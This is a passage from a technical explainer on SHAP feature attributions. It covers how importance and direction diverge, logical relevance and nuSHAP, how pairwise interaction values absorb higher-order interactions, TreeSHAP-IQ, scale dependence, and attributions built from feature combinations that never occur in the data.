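Tree ensembles are easier in this respect. If the other features stay fixed, the output can change only at thresholds where some tree splits on the feature of interest. If an ensemble has 200 different thresholds for blood pressure, a patient's exact curve takes 201 evaluations, one in each gap between adjacent thresholds and one beyond each end. Some points on the curve may describe implausible patients.

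### A separate number for direction

People often want one direction per feature for the whole dataset. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, argue that a SHAP importance ranking can't supply it, and prove that importance and direction can come apart. Their proof uses a U-shaped effect. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, let $x_1$ be symmetric around 0, and let the model be

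$$f(x_1,x_2)=a(x_1^2-1)+c\,x_2.$$

Since the model is additive and each term averages 0, the SHAP values are the two terms themselves, $a(x_1^2-1)$ and $cx_2$. If $a$ is large enough relative to $c$, $x_1$ has the larger average absolute SHAP value. For example, with standard normal features and $a=c=1$, the averages are about 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$. But the best linear fit to the model's output has a coefficient of 0 for $x_1$ and $c$ for $x_2$, so $x_1$ has no overall direction even though it ranks as the more important feature.

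The φ-table lists the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values, showing each one's SHAP importance next to a linear regression coefficient and its confidence interval. The regression is fitted to the model's predictions using only those features. The table also reports how well the regression reproduces the model's predictions and how much the coefficients change when the rows are resampled.

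So the directions in the φ-table come from the linear regression, a simpler substitute for the model. SHAP is used only to select the regression's features.

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated data with two features that had straight-line effects, one with a symmetric curved effect, a pair that mattered through their interaction, a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture of other features, and pure noise. They ran 100 replications with 2,500 rows each and used 1,200 of them for the explanation. The regression gave the two straight-line features the right sign every time. The rank correlation between SHAP importance and coefficient size averaged only 0.46, and about 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. The regression wrongly gave a strong direction to features without one at an average rate of 7%.

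The perfect score for signs is not very impressive, because a linear regression should have little trouble with linear effects. The regression did less well in models of real bike rental data, where the confidence interval included zero for 36% of the features that SHAP had selected and the regression explained only about 40% of the variation in the model's output. An analyst who looked only at the SHAP ranking would not see either problem.

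A coefficient can also mislead when its confidence interval is narrow. If $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficient of the line fitted to $x^2$ is the average of $x^3$, which is positive if the data have a long right tail and negative if they have a long left tail. The coefficient for the same U-shaped model can therefore be positive in one sample and negative in another, and it has the wrong sign for anyone on the arm of the U that slopes the other way.

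### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang make a more basic criticism of SHAP. They construct models in which SHAP gives more credit to a feature that can't change a prediction by itself than to the feature that determines it. Their criticism rests on a logical definition of relevance, drawn from research that uses formal logic to explain models.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set out the definition. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the prediction at a row $v$ if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take:

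$$\text{for every } x:\quad x_S=v_S\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v).$$

A set of features is an abductive explanation if fixing their values guarantees the prediction and removing any feature from the set destroys that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. For numerical outputs, two predictions can count as equal when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

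In the earlier risk tree, a fever is irrelevant in this sense for a patient without a cough, and it still gets a SHAP value of +10. There, at least, the relevant feature had a larger value. An example that Olivier Létoffé devised in 2024, and that Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents in general form, reverses the ranking. Two features can each be 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common:

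| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take the row where both features are 1. The value of $x_1$ guarantees a prediction of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. Now for the SHAP values. The average prediction is 0.5. Knowing only $x_1$ gives 1, knowing only $x_2$ gives 1.5 (the average of 2 and 1), and knowing both gives 1. Therefore

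$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-1.5)\bigr]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(1.5-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.5.$$

SHAP gives all of the credit to $x_2$, which has no effect on this row's prediction, and none to $x_1$, which does have an effect. Changing $x_1$ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero because $x_1=1$ raises the prediction by 0.5 when $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by 0.5 when $x_2$ is known, and the two cancel.

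The error has no upper limit. If the predictions for $x_1=0$ are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, the SHAP values are 0 and $\alpha$. The table above uses $\alpha=\tfrac12$. With $\alpha=100$, the SHAP value of $x_2$ is 100, even though the prediction is still 1 and doesn't depend on $x_2$. As with Trees A and B, the attribution depends on the model's output at inputs far from the row.

A tree with three features shows the same thing. It predicts 1 whenever $x_1=1$. For one such row, Létoffé and colleagues calculate SHAP values of 0 for $x_1$ and 0.083 and −0.5 for the other two features. Two of the tree's other leaves, which only rows with $x_1=0$ can reach, predict 4 and 7. Marques-Silva reports that changing these predictions to 2 and 3 changes the SHAP values to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, so $x_1$ now has the largest.

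### How much the examples prove

These models are artificial, but Marques-Silva reports how often the problem occurs across all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero SHAP value for at least one row. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for some row, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value.

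Those percentages include every function that has the problem in at least one of its 16 rows. An irrelevant feature ranks first in only 1,664 of the 1,048,576 rows, or about 0.16%. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so neither way of counting shows how often SHAP misleads people in practice. However, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that functions with the wrong ranking exist for any number of variables, so the problem isn't confined to tiny models. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) add in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that the sign of a SHAP value has no direct bearing on whether a feature is relevant.

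One reply is that SHAP was never meant to measure this kind of relevance. Its value function averages over unknown features, which is different from giving a guarantee that holds for every possible input. Marques-Silva grants that the axioms behind Shapley values have no immediate connection with relevance. He objects to what people have claimed for Shapley values, and quotes a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

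That promise holds only in the sense that SHAP gives a feature zero if learning its value never changes $v(S)$, whichever other features are known. In the example, learning $x_2$ changes the expected prediction when $x_1$ is unknown, so the credit of 0.5 is consistent with SHAP's rules. But a rejected loan applicant who asks what mattered probably wants to know what could have changed the decision on their own application, and the SHAP ranking in the example is wrong for that question.

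Relevance does not distinguish a feature that could change the output slightly from one that could reverse a decision, if both changes exceed the tolerance. It also covers every combination of feature values, however unlikely. In a large ensemble with numerical outputs and no tolerance, almost any feature the model uses could be relevant.

### nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and his colleagues don't want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the value function, and their replacement is

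$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The usual Shapley formula then divides the 1 among the features. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ alone guarantees the prediction and $x_2$ alone doesn't, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, points out that earlier alternatives built on abductive explanations were not Shapley values.

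The program nuSHAP first appeared in Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), *The Explanation Game*, and Marques-Silva still called it a prototype in July 2026. Proving that a set of known features guarantees a complex model's prediction can take too long, so nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of rows, such as the training data. If no row in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction, the program counts the set as sufficient. The guarantee may still fail for an input outside the sample. nuSHAP then estimates the Shapley values by sampling.

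Marques-Silva compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. His score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings and gives more weight to the top places. When he ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, the average score was 0.84 for the small iris flower dataset, 0.31 for census data on adults and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. He concludes that the SHAP package produces very poor results. But the comparison shows only that the two methods disagree, which counts against SHAP only for readers who already accept relevance as the standard.

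A value function of zeros and ones also discards a lot of information. A set of features that makes a prediction 99% certain gets the same value as an empty set. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, acknowledge that neglecting such insufficient sets may be a downside of their approach.

A nuSHAP score doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. Learning another feature's value can create a guarantee of the prediction but never destroy one, so the score can't be negative. In the model $f(x)=x^2$, knowing $x$ guarantees the prediction and knowing nothing doesn't, so the score of $x$ is 1 both at $x=-2$, where raising $x$ lowers the output, and at $x=2$, where raising $x$ increases it.

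## Products of two and three features: what pairwise interaction values mix together

In a product of two features, the direction of one feature's effect depends on the value of the other, whereas in the U-shaped model it depended on the feature's own value. An example is $f(x)=x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and each has mean 0. Raising $x_1$ by 1 changes the output by $x_2$, so the output rises in rows where $x_2$ is positive and falls in rows where it is negative.

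The average prediction is 0. Someone who knows only $x_1$ still expects a prediction of 0, because $x_2$ averages 0, and the same holds for someone who knows only $x_2$. The prediction moves to $x_1x_2$ only when both are known. Whichever feature comes second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

In a SHAP dependence plot for $x_1$, each dot lies on a line through the origin with slope $x_2/2$. If $x_2$ is always 1 or −1, the dots form an X. If $x_2$ follows a bell curve, they form a bow tie. The average height is 0 at every value of $x_1$, so the dots show no overall slope, and the partial dependence curve is also flat. The vertical scatter still reveals an interaction, and coloring the dots by $x_2$ would show the correct direction of $x_1$'s effect at each value of $x_2$, but with half the model's slope.

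### Why an interaction value is not a synergy

The difference of differences for a row is $x_1x_2-0-0+0$, so the whole interaction is $x_1x_2$. Each feature's SHAP interaction value is half of this, $x_1x_2/2$, and both main effects are 0.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Whole interaction | Effect of raising $x_1$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | Output rises by 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Output falls by 1 |
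| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Output rises by 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | Output falls by 1 |

In this model, raising $x_2$ by 1 always adds 1 to the effect of $x_1$, and a linear regression with a product term would have a single interaction coefficient of +1. The SHAP interaction value still changes sign, because it measures whether the prediction for one row is above or below what the main effects alone would give. Its sign therefore doesn't show whether the two features strengthen each other (synergy) or weaken each other (antagonism).

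If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and are still independent, the whole interaction is

$$(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2).$$

The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the product $x_1x_2$ is positive if both features are on the same side of their averages in the background sample, and negative if they are on opposite sides. Its sign can therefore change with the background sample. For a row with both features at 3, the interaction is +1 if both averages are 2, but −1 if the average of $x_2$ is 4 instead.

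Model A in the fever-and-cough example is also a product. Its whole interaction is +20 for a patient with both symptoms and for a patient with neither, although nobody would describe the second patient as a case of synergy between fever and cough.

To see the sign of an interaction, one can plot the interaction values against one feature and color the dots by the other, as Lundberg and colleagues did for blood pressure and age. For $x_1x_2$, the dots plotted against $x_1$ would slope upward where $x_2$ is high and downward where it is low, which correctly shows that $x_2$ increases the effect of $x_1$. Averaging the interaction values over the data doesn't recover the sign, because the average is 0 when the features are independent. The average of their absolute values shows only how strong the interaction is.

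### Three features

For $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3$, again with independent features that have mean 0, the prediction is 1 in the row where all three features are 1. The expected prediction is 0 until all three are known, so the last feature revealed is credited with the full increase from 0 to 1. Each feature comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each SHAP value is 1/3.

For the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the pairwise formula averages the difference of differences over two cases. If $x_3$ is unknown, it is $0-0-0+0=0$. If $x_3$ is known, it is $1-0-0+0=1$. Each case has a weight of ½, and each feature of the pair gets half of the result:

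$$\Phi_{1,2}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1\right)=\tfrac14.$$

The SHAP main effect of $x_1$ is its SHAP value minus its two interaction values, $\tfrac13-\tfrac14-\tfrac14=-\tfrac16$. The full matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac16&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac14&-\tfrac16&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac14&-\tfrac16\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries add up to −½ and the six other entries add up to 3/2, so the total is 1, the difference between the prediction and the average. But none of the entries describes something the model contains, because no single feature or pair changes the average output on its own, and the only effect is the joint effect of all three features.

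*Explainable AI for Trees* presents this matrix as a way to consider main effects and interactions separately. That works if the model has interactions between at most two features. The matrix has no cell for an interaction among three or more features, so SHAP divides it among the cells for pairs and main effects. Each pair gets $1/(k-1)$ of an interaction among $k$ features, and each main effect gets $1/k-1/2$ of it. For $k=2$ these shares are 1 and 0, as they should be. For $k=3$ they are ½ and −1/6, and for $k=4$ they are 1/3 and −1/4.

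These shares make the pairwise values in the matrix easier to distort than the main effects. A three-way interaction reverses the sign of a main effect only if it has the same sign as that effect and is more than six times as large. To reverse the sign of a pairwise interaction, it only needs to have the opposite sign and be more than twice as large. Small three-way interactions can also add up, since each pair among the mortality model's 79 features belongs to 77 triples.

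This problem can appear as vertical scatter in a plot of main effects. For any other row, every entry of the matrix is multiplied by $x_1x_2x_3$, so if $x_3$ changes from 1 to −1, the main effect of $x_1$ goes from −1/6 to +1/6, although $x_1$ hasn't changed. A model with no interactions among three or more features can't produce such scatter, because each main effect depends only on its own feature. Lundberg and colleagues' plot of the main effect of blood pressure had almost no scatter, which suggests that higher-order interactions barely affect that main effect. If the features are independent, the scatter averages out, so the average height of the plot at each value of $x_1$ is still correct.

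### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The shares come from a functional decomposition, which writes a model as a constant plus one function for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on:

$$f(x)=f_\varnothing+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

A function can be split up like this in many ways, because any amount can move from one term to another. The value function $v$ settles the choice. The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. The main effect $f_i$ is the change in the expected prediction when only feature $i$ becomes known. Each larger term is whatever its features add beyond all the smaller terms among them, for example

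$$f_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-f_1-f_2-f_\varnothing.$$

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that, conversely, every decomposition corresponds to exactly one value function, provided that $v(S)$ depends only on the known features and equals the prediction when all features are known. Choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP therefore means choosing between two decompositions of the same model.

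SHAP then divides each term equally among its features, as in the link to partial dependence described earlier. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write this out for three features:

$$\phi_1=f_1+\tfrac12(f_{12}+f_{13})+\tfrac13f_{123}.$$

The paper connects the terms to functional ANOVA, a statistical decomposition whose terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output can be divided among them. An August 2026 revision clarifies that the formula for $\phi_1$ always holds, but that the terms have this statistical meaning only if the features are independent. If the features are dependent, the conditional version can contain an interaction that the model lacks, as in the earlier example of two identical features.

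Whether a product has main effects depends on the data. Suppose each of three independent features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is still $x_1x_2x_3$. It predicts 1 if all three features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Writing each feature as its average plus a deviation and multiplying out gives

$$\tfrac18+\tfrac14\sum_i\left(x_i-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\sum_{i<j}\left(x_i-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_j-\tfrac12\right)+\prod_i\left(x_i-\tfrac12\right).$$

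In the row where all features are 1, the constant and each of the seven other terms equal 1/8. SHAP's matrix gets all the signs right, but it gives each main effect as 5/48, which is 17% too small, and each whole pairwise interaction as 3/16, which is 50% too large. The mean-zero example is therefore an extreme case, and features that are always 0 or 1 often have main effects large enough to keep their signs.

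A single row of SHAP values carries even less information. At the row $(1,1,1)$ with mean-zero features, the additive model $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$ and the product $x_1x_2x_3$ both give each feature a SHAP value of 1/3. Bordt and von Luxburg note that individual SHAP values can't show whether a model consists of main effects or complex interactions.

Hiabu and colleagues show the same loss of information in SHAP importance rankings. They simulated data from

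$$x_1+x_3+x_2x_3-2x_2x_3x_4$$

and fitted an XGBoost model. The average absolute SHAP values ranked $x_1$ and $x_3$ as equally important. The decomposition separated them: $x_1$ had only a main effect, while $x_3$ also took part in interactions. It also showed that $x_2$ and $x_4$ mattered only through interactions.

In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day and the temperature interacted more strongly on days off than on working days. This is a three-way interaction, so a matrix of pairwise interaction values would have spread it over the three pairs and the three main effects. Whether the day was a working day had no main effect, although it strongly changed the effect of the hour.

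Computing every term is generally slow, since there are $2^M$ of them, but the structure of trees limits how many can be nonzero. A leaf's prediction depends only on the features along its path, so trees with a maximum depth of 2 can't contain an interaction among three features. For marginal SHAP and path-dependent Tree SHAP, limiting the depth to 2 before training therefore removes the mixing completely, though it may make the model less accurate. Hiabu and colleagues' R package, glex, uses this structure to calculate every term for XGBoost models with shallow trees.

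For other models, having too few background rows can make the estimates wrong. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a checkerboard function, which outputs 0 or 1 depending on the square a row falls in and consists of a single interaction. When they had too few rows to estimate the averages, they found lower-order effects that the function doesn't have. With a three-dimensional checkerboard, these false effects disappeared once there were enough rows. With a seven-dimensional one, the researchers could detect the interaction reliably but not measure it precisely, even with up to a million rows. A real higher-order interaction can therefore produce false pairwise interactions when the background sample is small.

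### Other ways to divide a three-way interaction

Several methods, including the SHAP matrix, assign values to groups of at most two features. They must all divide a three-way interaction among these smaller groups, but they do so in different ways.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values extend the SHAP matrix to groups of up to $n$ features. For $n=1$ they are SHAP values, and for $n=2$ they are SHAP interaction values, with the two halves of each pair added together. When $n$ equals the number of features, they are the terms of the functional decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the values for age in a nearest-neighbor income model with $n$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 10. The vertical scatter shrank as $n$ grew, and at 10, the number of features, the dots formed a clean curve.

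*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2019) introduces the Shapley-Taylor index, which averages over random orders of the features, as the Shapley value does. When the index stops at pairs, it gives a single feature the change in the prediction when that feature is the first to become known, which is its main effect $f_i$. It gives a pair its difference of differences, measured when the features that come before both of them are known. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the pair $x_1,x_2$ gets 1 if $x_3$ comes first and 0 otherwise. Since $x_3$ comes first in a third of the orders, the pair's average is 1/3. The same holds for the other pairs, and each single feature gets 0.

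*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits values for single features and pairs so that, for any set of known features, the values within the set add up as closely as possible to the change in the expected prediction. The fit minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and must be exact when no features or all features are known.

For the three-way product, let each feature get $a$ and each pair get $b$. The exact fit for the full set requires $3a+3b=1$. The expected prediction is 0 for any one or two known features, so the errors are $a$ for one feature and $2a+b$ for two. Sets of both sizes have equal weight here, and minimizing $a^2+(2a+b)^2$ gives $a=-1/6$ and $b=1/2$. These are the same numbers as in the SHAP matrix, but the two methods differ for a product of four features:

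| Method, stopping at pairs | Three-way product: each feature | Three-way product: each pair | Four-way product: each feature | Four-way product: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values (n-Shapley, $n=2$) | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

In every case, the values add up to 1. This isn't true of the Shapley interaction index, from which Lundberg and colleagues took their pairwise values. For the three-way product, the index gives each feature its full SHAP value of 1/3 and each pair 1/2, for a total of 2.5. The SHAP matrix brings the total back to 1 by reducing the values of the single features, which makes its main effects negative.

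Shapley-Taylor gives the correct main effects and puts all higher-order interactions into the pairwise values. Faith-Shap gives the closest overall approximation. For the three-way product, its errors are −1/6 when one feature is known and +1/6 when two are, whereas Shapley-Taylor's are 0 and 1/3. The SHAP matrix gives each pair's average difference of differences over all sets of other features. Shapley-Taylor is the safest choice for finding the direction of a main effect, because higher-order interactions can't change its single-feature values. But the pairwise values from all three methods can include interactions with a third feature.

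All three methods solve the problem if they compute interaction values up to the order of the model's largest interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the methods then agree with each other and with the functional decomposition, for marginal SHAP in general and for conditional SHAP when the features are independent. For the three-way product, each method would assign 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else if it computed values up to triples.

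All of these indices still require a choice of value function. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that Shapley-Taylor computed with the marginal value function assigns zero to features the model ignores, but this does not hold with the conditional one.

### TreeSHAP-IQ

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, made it practical to calculate interactions of any order for tree ensembles. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, calculates the Shapley interaction index for all groups of features of a chosen size, and n-Shapley values can be derived from these results. It extends Linear TreeShap's polynomials from single features to groups and goes through each tree once per row. With different weights, it can also calculate Shapley-Taylor values and Faith-Shap values for the largest groups.

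For groups of $s$ features out of $M$, one tree with $L$ leaves and maximum depth $D$ takes

$$O\!\left(LD\binom{M-1}{s-1}\right)$$

time per row. With 20 features, this bound is 19 times the cost of SHAP values for pairs, 171 times for triples and 3,876 times for groups of five. The actual cost is lower, because the algorithm skips a group until all its features have appeared on the path. Compared with a direct calculation over all sets of features, TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times as fast on a German credit dataset with 20 features, but no faster on California housing data with 8. Storage also grows quickly. The kidney model's 333 features form about 6.1 million triples, and each patient has a value for every one of them.

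In the housing data, latitude had a positive SHAP value for one district, which suggests that being at that latitude raised the predicted price. When Muschalik and colleagues added pairwise interactions, most of this contribution moved to the pair of latitude and longitude. The predicted price depended on the exact location, so the SHAP value of latitude alone was weak evidence of the effect of moving north or south.

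For one applicant in the credit data, having no checking account had a strong effect by itself, but loan size mattered mainly in combination with other features. Its interaction with the installment rate raised the model's output, while its interaction with loan length lowered it. For another prediction from the same dataset, interactions were calculated among up to seven features. The effects became small at five features and almost vanished at six and seven. A matrix of pairs would have missed this model's interactions among three or more features.

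More accurate models didn't always show more interaction. On the bike data, XGBoost explained 95% of the variance and showed strong interactions in the two randomly chosen predictions, while another boosted model explained 84% and showed few. On census data, XGBoost was more accurate than a random forest but showed less interaction. Muschalik and colleagues caution that two predictions can't establish how much interaction a whole model contains.

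Muschalik and colleagues also used path-dependent values throughout, so the order of the splits can affect their interaction values, as it does ordinary SHAP values. TreeSHAP-IQ can calculate marginal interactions instead, but the computing time then grows with the number of background rows. Nobody had yet tested whether people understand a model better when they see its higher-order interactions, and they list this as future work.

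### Interactions that depend on the output scale

Even a complete decomposition describes interactions on one scale only. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive, then

$$\log(x_1x_2)=\log x_1+\log x_2,$$

so a model with an interaction becomes an additive one when its output is a logarithm.

Suppose each feature is independently 1 or 4 with equal probability. For the row with $x_1=4$ and $x_2=1$, the prediction is 4 and the average prediction is 6.25. The SHAP values are +2.625 for $x_1$ and −4.875 for $x_2$, each including −1.125 from their interaction. If the model instead outputs the base-2 logarithm of the product, the prediction and the average are both 2, the SHAP values are +1 and −1, and there is no interaction. So $x_2$ looks almost twice as important as $x_1$ on the original scale, but equally important on the log scale.

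A change of scale can also reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose a model predicts 1 death per 1,000 people each year for people with neither of two risk factors, 2 for people with either one, and 3.5 for people with both. If the four groups are equally common, the whole interaction for someone with both risk factors is

$$\tfrac14(3.5-2-2+1)=+0.125$$

deaths per 1,000. On the scale of natural logarithms, it is

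$$\tfrac14(\log3.5-\log2-\log2+\log1)\approx-0.033.$$

The two risk factors together add more deaths than the sum of what each adds alone, but they multiply the death rate by less than the product of their separate multipliers. A plot from a Cox model, such as the mortality model, would show a negative interaction, while a plot of predicted deaths would show a positive one. Each risk factor's effect has the same direction in both plots.

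## Nearly identical inputs: attributions from feature combinations that never occur

The products in the last section had independent features, so any combination of their values could occur in the data. But many real datasets contain features that are almost copies of each other, such as an applicant's credit scores from two agencies. Very different functions can then fit the data equally well, and marginal SHAP can give the same feature opposite directions in two such functions.

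Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal and equal in every row. The models $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1-x_2$ both predict $2x$ when both features equal $x$, so no test on such rows could distinguish them. But raising $x_2$ alone raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

In the row $(1,1)$, both models predict 2, and both have an average prediction of 0. When only $x_1$ is known, marginal SHAP fixes it at 1 and averages over all values of $x_2$, whose mean is 0:

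| | $x_1+x_2$ | $3x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ known | 1 | 3 |
| Only $x_2$ known | 1 | −1 |
| Both known | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | ½[(1 − 0) + (2 − 1)] = 1 | ½[(3 − 0) + (2 + 1)] = 3 |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | ½[(1 − 0) + (2 − 1)] = 1 | ½[(−1 − 0) + (2 − 3)] = −1 |

A SHAP dependence plot would not reveal the problem. Both models are additive, so the plot for $x_2$ is a line with no scatter, rising for one model and falling for the other.

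These two models belong to a large family. Adding any multiple of $x_1-x_2$ to a model doesn't change its predictions on the data, so $(1+c)x_1+(1-c)x_2$ fits equally well for every $c$, and its SHAP values at $(1,1)$ are $1+c$ and $1-c$. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, analyze a similar family in which the two features are only nearly equal because each is a shared variable plus its own small error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1-x_2$ typically differ by about 0.03, while the SHAP values at $(1,1)$ are the same as before. The paper also shows that the gap between the difference in predictions and the difference in SHAP values has no upper limit. With the same errors, the predictions of $10(x_1-x_2)$ are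 typically about 0.14 away from zero, but its SHAP values at $(1,1)$ are +10 and −10.

Ordinary linear regression can produce a model like $3x_1-x_2$. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody fits the regression to 1,000 rows with the nearly equal features above. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients quite precisely, but each coefficient has a standard error of about 2.2. The coefficient of $x_2$ comes out negative in about a third of such samples.

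### Interactions that appear and disappear

Interactions have the same problem. Take the models $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2$, again with two features that are always equal. They differ only by $(x_1-x_2)^2$, which is zero in every row, so both predict $2x^2$. The average of a squared standard normal variable is 1, so the average prediction is 2 in both. At $(1,1)$:

| | $2x_1x_2$ | $x_1^2+x_2^2$ |
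|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 2 | 2 |
| Only $x_1$ known | 0 | 2 |
| Only $x_2$ known | 0 | 2 |
| Both known | 2 | 2 |
| Total interaction | 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4 | 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0 |

The ordinary SHAP values do not show this difference. In a row where both features equal $x$, each feature gets $x^2-1$ in both models, so the dependence plots are identical U-shaped curves with no scatter. The plots differ only if the analyst separates main effects from interactions, as Lundberg and colleagues did for blood pressure. The main effects then contain the whole curve for $x_1^2+x_2^2$, whereas for $2x_1x_2$ each main effect is a flat line at −2 and the curve is in the interaction.

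The figure of 4 depends on how the background values are drawn. When neither feature is known, marginal SHAP usually takes both values from the same background row, where they are equal. Some versions draw each unknown feature separately, which lowers the average of $2x_1x_2$ from 2 to 0 and the total interaction from 4 to 2. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that separate draws produce even more unrealistic inputs, although the analysts in its study rated that version the clearest.

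### Points the model never learned

The two models get different SHAP values because marginal SHAP pairs a known $x_1$ with an unrelated $x_2$. To estimate the prediction when only $x_1=1$ is known, the program might take $x_2=-2$ from a background row and run the model on $(1,-2)$. This point is off-distribution because the two features are never that far apart in the data. The model $x_1+x_2$ gives −1 there, and $3x_1-x_2$ gives 5. In just over half of the pairings, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1.

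With two features, it is easy to see how much depends on these points. The Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1+\phi_2=v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_1-\phi_2=v(\{1\})-v(\{2\}).$$

The first equation uses the model only at real rows, so two models with the same predictions on those rows have the same sum of SHAP values for the pair. The second uses only the mixed points, so the model's predictions away from the data determine how that sum is split between the two features. The total interaction also depends on the mixed points.

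Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that attributions can depend on impossible feature combinations even when no features are near-copies. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal and an analyst has added a third feature, $x_3=x_1x_2$. For the row $(2,3,6)$, when only the first two features are known, $x_3$ is taken from other rows, so the model might have to make a prediction for $(2,3,-0.5)$, even though $x_3$ must be 6. Kumar and colleagues object that the model has learned little about such inputs and that its output there affects the explanation even though it may be irrelevant to the row being explained. The same thing happens in medical data that include height, weight and body mass index. A row that mixes values from different patients can describe somebody 1.9 meters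 tall who weighs 60 kilograms and has a body mass index of 35, instead of about 17.

Adding a feature $x_3$ that always equals $x_1x_2$ also makes it unclear whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. A model that outputs $x_3$ and a model that outputs $x_1x_2$ agree on every row. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero. At $(x_1,x_2,x_3)=(2,3,6)$, marginal SHAP attributes the first model's entire prediction of 6 to $x_3$ and shows no interaction. For the second model, it attributes 3 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, all from their interaction.

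Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove a general version. If $S$ is the set of known features, a row that combines those features from one file with the remaining features from another, independently chosen file has the distribution

$$P(X_S)\,P(X_{\bar S}),$$

which equals the distribution of real rows only if the two groups of features are independent. In malware detection they aren't, because packing a program to hide its contents, for example, changes its headers, its text strings and its byte frequencies all at once. A mixed row might have the headers of one program and the byte frequencies of another.

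Mohseni and colleagues conclude that marginal SHAP tests the model on combinations that no real program would have, but their proof supports only a weaker claim. Two features with a correlation of 0.1 also satisfy its condition, and almost any mixture of their values could be a real row. The harm from mixed rows depends on how strong the dependence is and on what the model outputs for them.

Someone can also alter a model's behavior on such points so that its explanations mislead, as Kumar and colleagues warn.

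### What trees return where there are no data

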